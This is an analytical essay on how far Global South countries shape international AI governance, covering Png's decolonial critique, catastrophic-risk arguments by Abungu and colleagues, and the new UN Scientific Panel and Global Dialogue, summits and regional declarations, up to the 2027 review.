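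The closest thing to criticism of Png's paper comes from writers who want to go further than she does. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, a parallel work in the same tradition, Mollema (2024) warns that reformers can adopt decolonial language and remove its radical force. Png's proposal to share decisions inside existing institutions could be criticised on those grounds. There appears to be no sustained published rebuttal of her paper, but this is only weak evidence in its favour, because most people who cite it already share its outlook and those who don't can ignore it.

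### The argument from catastrophic risk

As a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, Png told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, that she had entered the field through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Her interest was in reducing poverty. She did not come to the subject as an opponent of AI safety, having belonged to a student group on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and worked with DeepMind on geographic representation in deciding which values a future general AI should follow.

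In the same profile, she calls AI safety "incredibly consequential". She also complains that people who study existential risk seem to overlook the genocides and extreme natural disasters already happening in the Global South, and that a small, unrepresentative community is answering questions about the future of civilisation. She wants researchers on long-term safety and on present harms to work together. She worries that advanced AI could lock in today's inequalities of power, a concern that belongs to both fields. Accordingly, she keeps runaway AI on the list of risks in her 2022 paper and adds others.

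Abungu and colleagues make a separate case for Southern involvement, based on catastrophic risk. They ask how Southern countries could affect whether someone builds a highly capable AI that pursues goals contrary to human values. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and such machines might one day train dangerous models. Companies also hire workers in poorer countries to rate AI answers, a step in training that those countries could regulate. Developers in India or Singapore could make openly released models more dangerous by modifying them. Southern governments could also strengthen or weaken a treaty.

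Abungu and colleagues support the last point with two precedents. India helped to get different duties for rich and poor countries into the 2015 Paris climate agreement. South Africa led the demand that public health come before drug patents, and in 2001 members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. This history resembles Png's, but they also draw a warning from it. If Southern governments decide that highly capable AI is essential for development, they may use the same influence to get weaker safety rules, and may relax their data and labour laws to attract AI companies.

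Abungu and colleagues agree with Png on some practical matters. They too want Southern governments involved from the start, and they too would favour stronger labour and data protection. Png would favour it because it protects workers and the public, and Abungu and colleagues because lax laws would make dangerous systems easier to build.

Researchers disagree about why a country should have a say in AI governance. Png argues that people who bear the burdens of AI have a claim to help govern it. Abungu and colleagues mostly argue from countries' leverage, so their case is strong for India and much weaker for Malawi. They acknowledge this weakness and add that excluding countries would create suspicion and upset many citizens of rich countries. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) also mentions fairness, but suggests that the strongest argument for wider involvement may be that AI rules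 have to be global to work. That argument supports including a country only as long as others need its compliance.

The sharper conflict is over who sets the agenda. Abungu and colleagues want researchers and advocates to persuade Southern policymakers that highly capable AI is a serious danger, for example through training conferences. By Png's standard, this includes them in a discussion whose main question someone else has already chosen. Similarly, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for wider representation, but also for continuously rating each country's participation and tying the results to its reputation. Png would presumably ask who does the rating. Safety advocates can answer that a catastrophe would harm Southern countries whether or not they had put it on the agenda, and that a government free to set its own priorities might choose fast growth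 over caution.

Abungu and colleagues, who chose catastrophic risk as their subject, belong to the ILINA Program, a research group based in Nairobi, so this is not a dispute between North and South. They cite a version of Png's paper for the idea that Southern countries could offer the world useful examples of governance, but treat that idea as outside their paper's scope. One of the three, Sumaya Nur Adan, was later lead author of the 2026 study of AI testing, which applies Png's paradox to the safety institutes.

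## Have newer global bodies given Global South countries power over AI rules?

Two years after Png's paper, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries had joined a sample of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

The sample covered the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Only G7 countries could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven. The figure of 118 is more informative. Those 118 countries include 48 of 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific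 group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one from Eastern Europe and none from the Western group.

That number also depends on the advisory body's sample, which left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, so counting its recommendation would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. Poorer countries were missing from the smaller groups but still took part in AI governance through UNESCO and the General Assembly.

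Joining an initiative also doesn't show how much say a country had. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty, the first binding international agreement on AI. None of them had signed it by July 2025. The advisory body still counted countries in the drafting group as participants.

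Png judges whether inclusion is real by who sets the agenda, who decides and who controls the money, a test she adapts from Nancy Fraser. Her call for democratic accountability adds a fourth criterion, who can hold the body to account.

### Two new UN bodies

In September 2024 UN members promised two new AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Both cover only non-military AI. The UN General Assembly gave them their powers in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

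| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Its 40 members, within a broad mandate | Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics |
| Who decides? | The members write a yearly report, which may not prescribe policy | Nobody takes binding decisions; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Who pays? | The UN, from existing resources, and voluntary donors | The same, with voluntary travel support for participants from developing countries |
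| Who can hold it to account? | The General Assembly, which appoints the members and can question the co-chairs | The General Assembly, whose president appoints the co-chairs |

Global South governments have more control over the agenda in the two newer bodies than they had in the OECD or the G7. They have gained little decision-making power, because neither body has much. Funding arrangements are weak, so a delegate from a poor country may need a donor to pay for the flight.

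### Who sits on the Scientific Panel?

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, chosen for expertise and for a balance of regions and sexes, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted no. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

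The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 people, of whom 18 are nationals of Global South countries, or 20 if China's two are included. The 18 include members from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than most European countries.

The Panel's balance changes when members are counted by where they work instead of by nationality. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found that more than half are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. Eight members are African by nationality, but only three are based in Africa, and one of those leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Kherroubi Garcia thinks the Panel still has Southern experience, because people who emigrate keep what they know. That is a fair point about knowledge, but a Senegalese professor at Princeton works with Princeton's computers and data, and Adan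 and colleagues' study found that those who held such resources tended to have control.

The Panel's members also come from a narrow range of occupations. Most are computer scientists or engineers, and four work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta or Salesforce. None of the published profiles mentions data labelling or a trade union. Png had made the same complaint about earlier bodies. The Panel may consult outsiders informally, so it could still hear from data labellers and trade unions.

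The Panel's choice of topics is a better sign. Before its first report, Danish (2026) proposed priorities for it in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. Danish wanted the Panel to estimate how much value AI companies extract from Southern data, find out who bears the costs of AI, and check whether existing forums represent Southern priorities. According to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the Panel's preliminary report in July 2026 warned that communities without resources may come to depend on systems developed elsewhere and not designed around their needs. Dependence was one of the four concerns Png identified as neglected. The Panel now treats it as a finding, but can't tell any government or company what to do about it.

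### What came out of Geneva?

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* promoted the first Dialogue as the moment when "every country has a seat at the table of AI". This overlooks UNESCO, but attendance was broad, with delegations from 163 countries coming to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Only 75 countries had joined anything in the advisory body's sample, so at least roughly 88 of the 118 that had joined nothing must have come. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also attended.

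The result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw opinion converging:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access;
- large gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment;
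- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, governments would disagree with these points, none of which obliges them to do anything.

Delegations agreed less on human rights than the list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis of their statements, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China. Türkiye's and Japan's statements did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned international human rights law, so the split doesn't follow the North-South divide.

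Southern campaigners wanted much more than their governments' joint statement offered. Five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, published their demands in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called for bans or moratoriums on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. They also wanted compulsory assessments of harm to people and the environment along the whole supply chain, including mining and labour, with affected communities taking part. As in the Huduma Namba case, there is a gap between government and citizens, so these campaigners would not necessarily get what they want if the Group of 77 gained more power over AI rules.

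They also made more ordinary requests about procedure, asking the UN to help Southern participants get visas, tell speakers that they were on the list, and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They wrote that women and Indigenous peoples were not sufficiently represented. A universal forum doesn't help people who can't get a visa to attend it, and the visa problem should be the easiest of their complaints for the UN to fix.

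The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think the Dialogue could achieve most on access to AI technology, which many delegations wanted. The UN already has a proposal to fund some of this. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level within two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily, so by Fraser's criterion the donors would keep control of the resources.

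### Summits with changing hosts

Britain began a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea and France hosted the next two, and India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi. The host government sets the agenda and chooses whom to invite. The other governments decide whether to sign the final declaration. No assembly appoints the organisers or can dismiss them.

Okolo and Raji criticised the lack of Southern leadership in the early summits and saw India's turn as host as a positive sign. Hosting gave a Southern government control of the agenda, but only for one meeting. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027 and has already chosen its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". India is also one of the few Southern countries with an AI industry and a market large enough to attract the leading companies, so its success as a host is weak evidence that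 Malawi could do the same.

The G7 has meanwhile become slightly more open to non-members. When France hosted the group in 2026, it involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One of the aims was to align AI rules among advanced economies. Kenya and Egypt therefore took part without much power, since the framework they were helping to discuss was intended mainly for other countries.

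### Declarations from the South

Some of the newer initiatives started in the Global South. In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa, which produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed it. The advisory body found that only six African states had joined any of the initiatives it counted.

African governments had far more control over this summit's agenda than over Bletchley's, and the theme was jobs for Africa's young workforce. But the local organiser, Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, ran the summit with the World Economic Forum. Png had criticised both the Forum and its slogan, "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the centre uses in its name.

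The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, at least 20 times the UN fund's initial target. If African governments raised and controlled that money, they would meet Fraser's criterion better than any UN body does. The fund is still a proposal, and the declaration's influence depends heavily on whether it is financed.

Regional documents also differ in how much of their content is their own. Okolo and Raji compare several:

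- Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles in their Santiago Declaration of 2023.
- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide in 2024 with seven principles similar to the OECD's.
- The African Union's strategy of 2024 sorts risks in its own way, with separate categories for environmental damage and for threats to African values.

Latin American countries had votes at UNESCO when it adopted the principles, so borrowing from it does not show weakness. ASEAN's guide is a better example of dependence, since no Southeast Asian country belonged to the OECD at the time. The African strategy shows the most independence and puts mining damage and electronic waste near its centre, as Png had wanted. But it is non-binding guidance for African states, and it would give them influence over global rules only if drafters elsewhere adopted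 its categories.

China has gone further and proposed a new institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* presents as a Chinese contribution to global governance. Smaller countries might gain some bargaining power from having two camps to choose between, but if China drafts the charter and pays the staff, they would face the same problem as in the OECD.

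### The case for small groups

Some of the most consequential talks on AI involve only the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

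Britain wants a somewhat larger group, the G20, to act. It chairs the G20 in 2027, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly he would seek a single set of global principles and standards. In November his office named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Brazil, India, Indonesia and the African Union are G20 members, so the South would be represented. It is unclear whether those members could change a British draft, given how closely the G20's 2019 principles followed the OECD's.

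The argument for small groups is that they can act quickly and control most of the industry. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, so those two governments could impose safety tests on most of the industry without waiting for the other 191 UN members. The UN took 22 months after the Global Digital Compact to hold a first two-day meeting, which made no decisions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* adds that with several centres of governance, a failure at one does not stop the rest.

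Supporters of universal bodies reply that AI spreads beyond the countries where companies build it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that only worldwide rules can prevent a race to the bottom on safety or deal with incidents that begin in one country and cause harm in another. Governments also have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing.

Both sides are right, but about different rules. Testing new models before release mostly requires the cooperation of the few governments that can order companies to do it. Rules on data, mining, labelling work and local trials need the cooperation of the countries where these things happen, and most of the neglected concerns Png raises fall under these rules. But even a narrow agreement on testing would affect countries that weren't part of it. If the United States and China delayed a model or restricted who could use it, every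 country that buys AI from abroad would be affected without having had a say.

### September 2026 and the 2027 review

That worry came up repeatedly when leaders met at the UN in September 2026. Finland and Norway had just launched an appeal to control frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, through testing before release and possibly a new international institution. Norway's government said 22 leaders supported it. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would control access. His position is consistent, because a slowdown could protect Pakistan from a dangerous system and also keep it far behind the leaders in AI.

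Other governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote wanted quite different things. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules. Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance, so a single rule probably couldn't satisfy both. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

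South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo both brought up their minerals. Png had treated mining mainly as a harm, but these governments also presented it as a reason to involve them, and South Africa asked for more processing and technological development in Africa. Abungu and colleagues had this kind of leverage in mind, though it isn't available to countries without cobalt.

UN members may decide whether to continue the new UN bodies' mandate when they review the Global Digital Compact, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The United States rejects both bodies as overreach, while the Group of 77 wants international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI's future. Judging by the vote of 117 to two, the United States could not close either body by voting against it, although 72 members did not vote. It could do more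 damage by staying away or discouraging donors, as the fate of UNESCO's information forum in the 1980s suggests.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, before the review. The United Nations lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. They have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Any text they agree on will go to the review. The ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, will therefore help decide what larger powers debate, but she can't make them accept the outcome.
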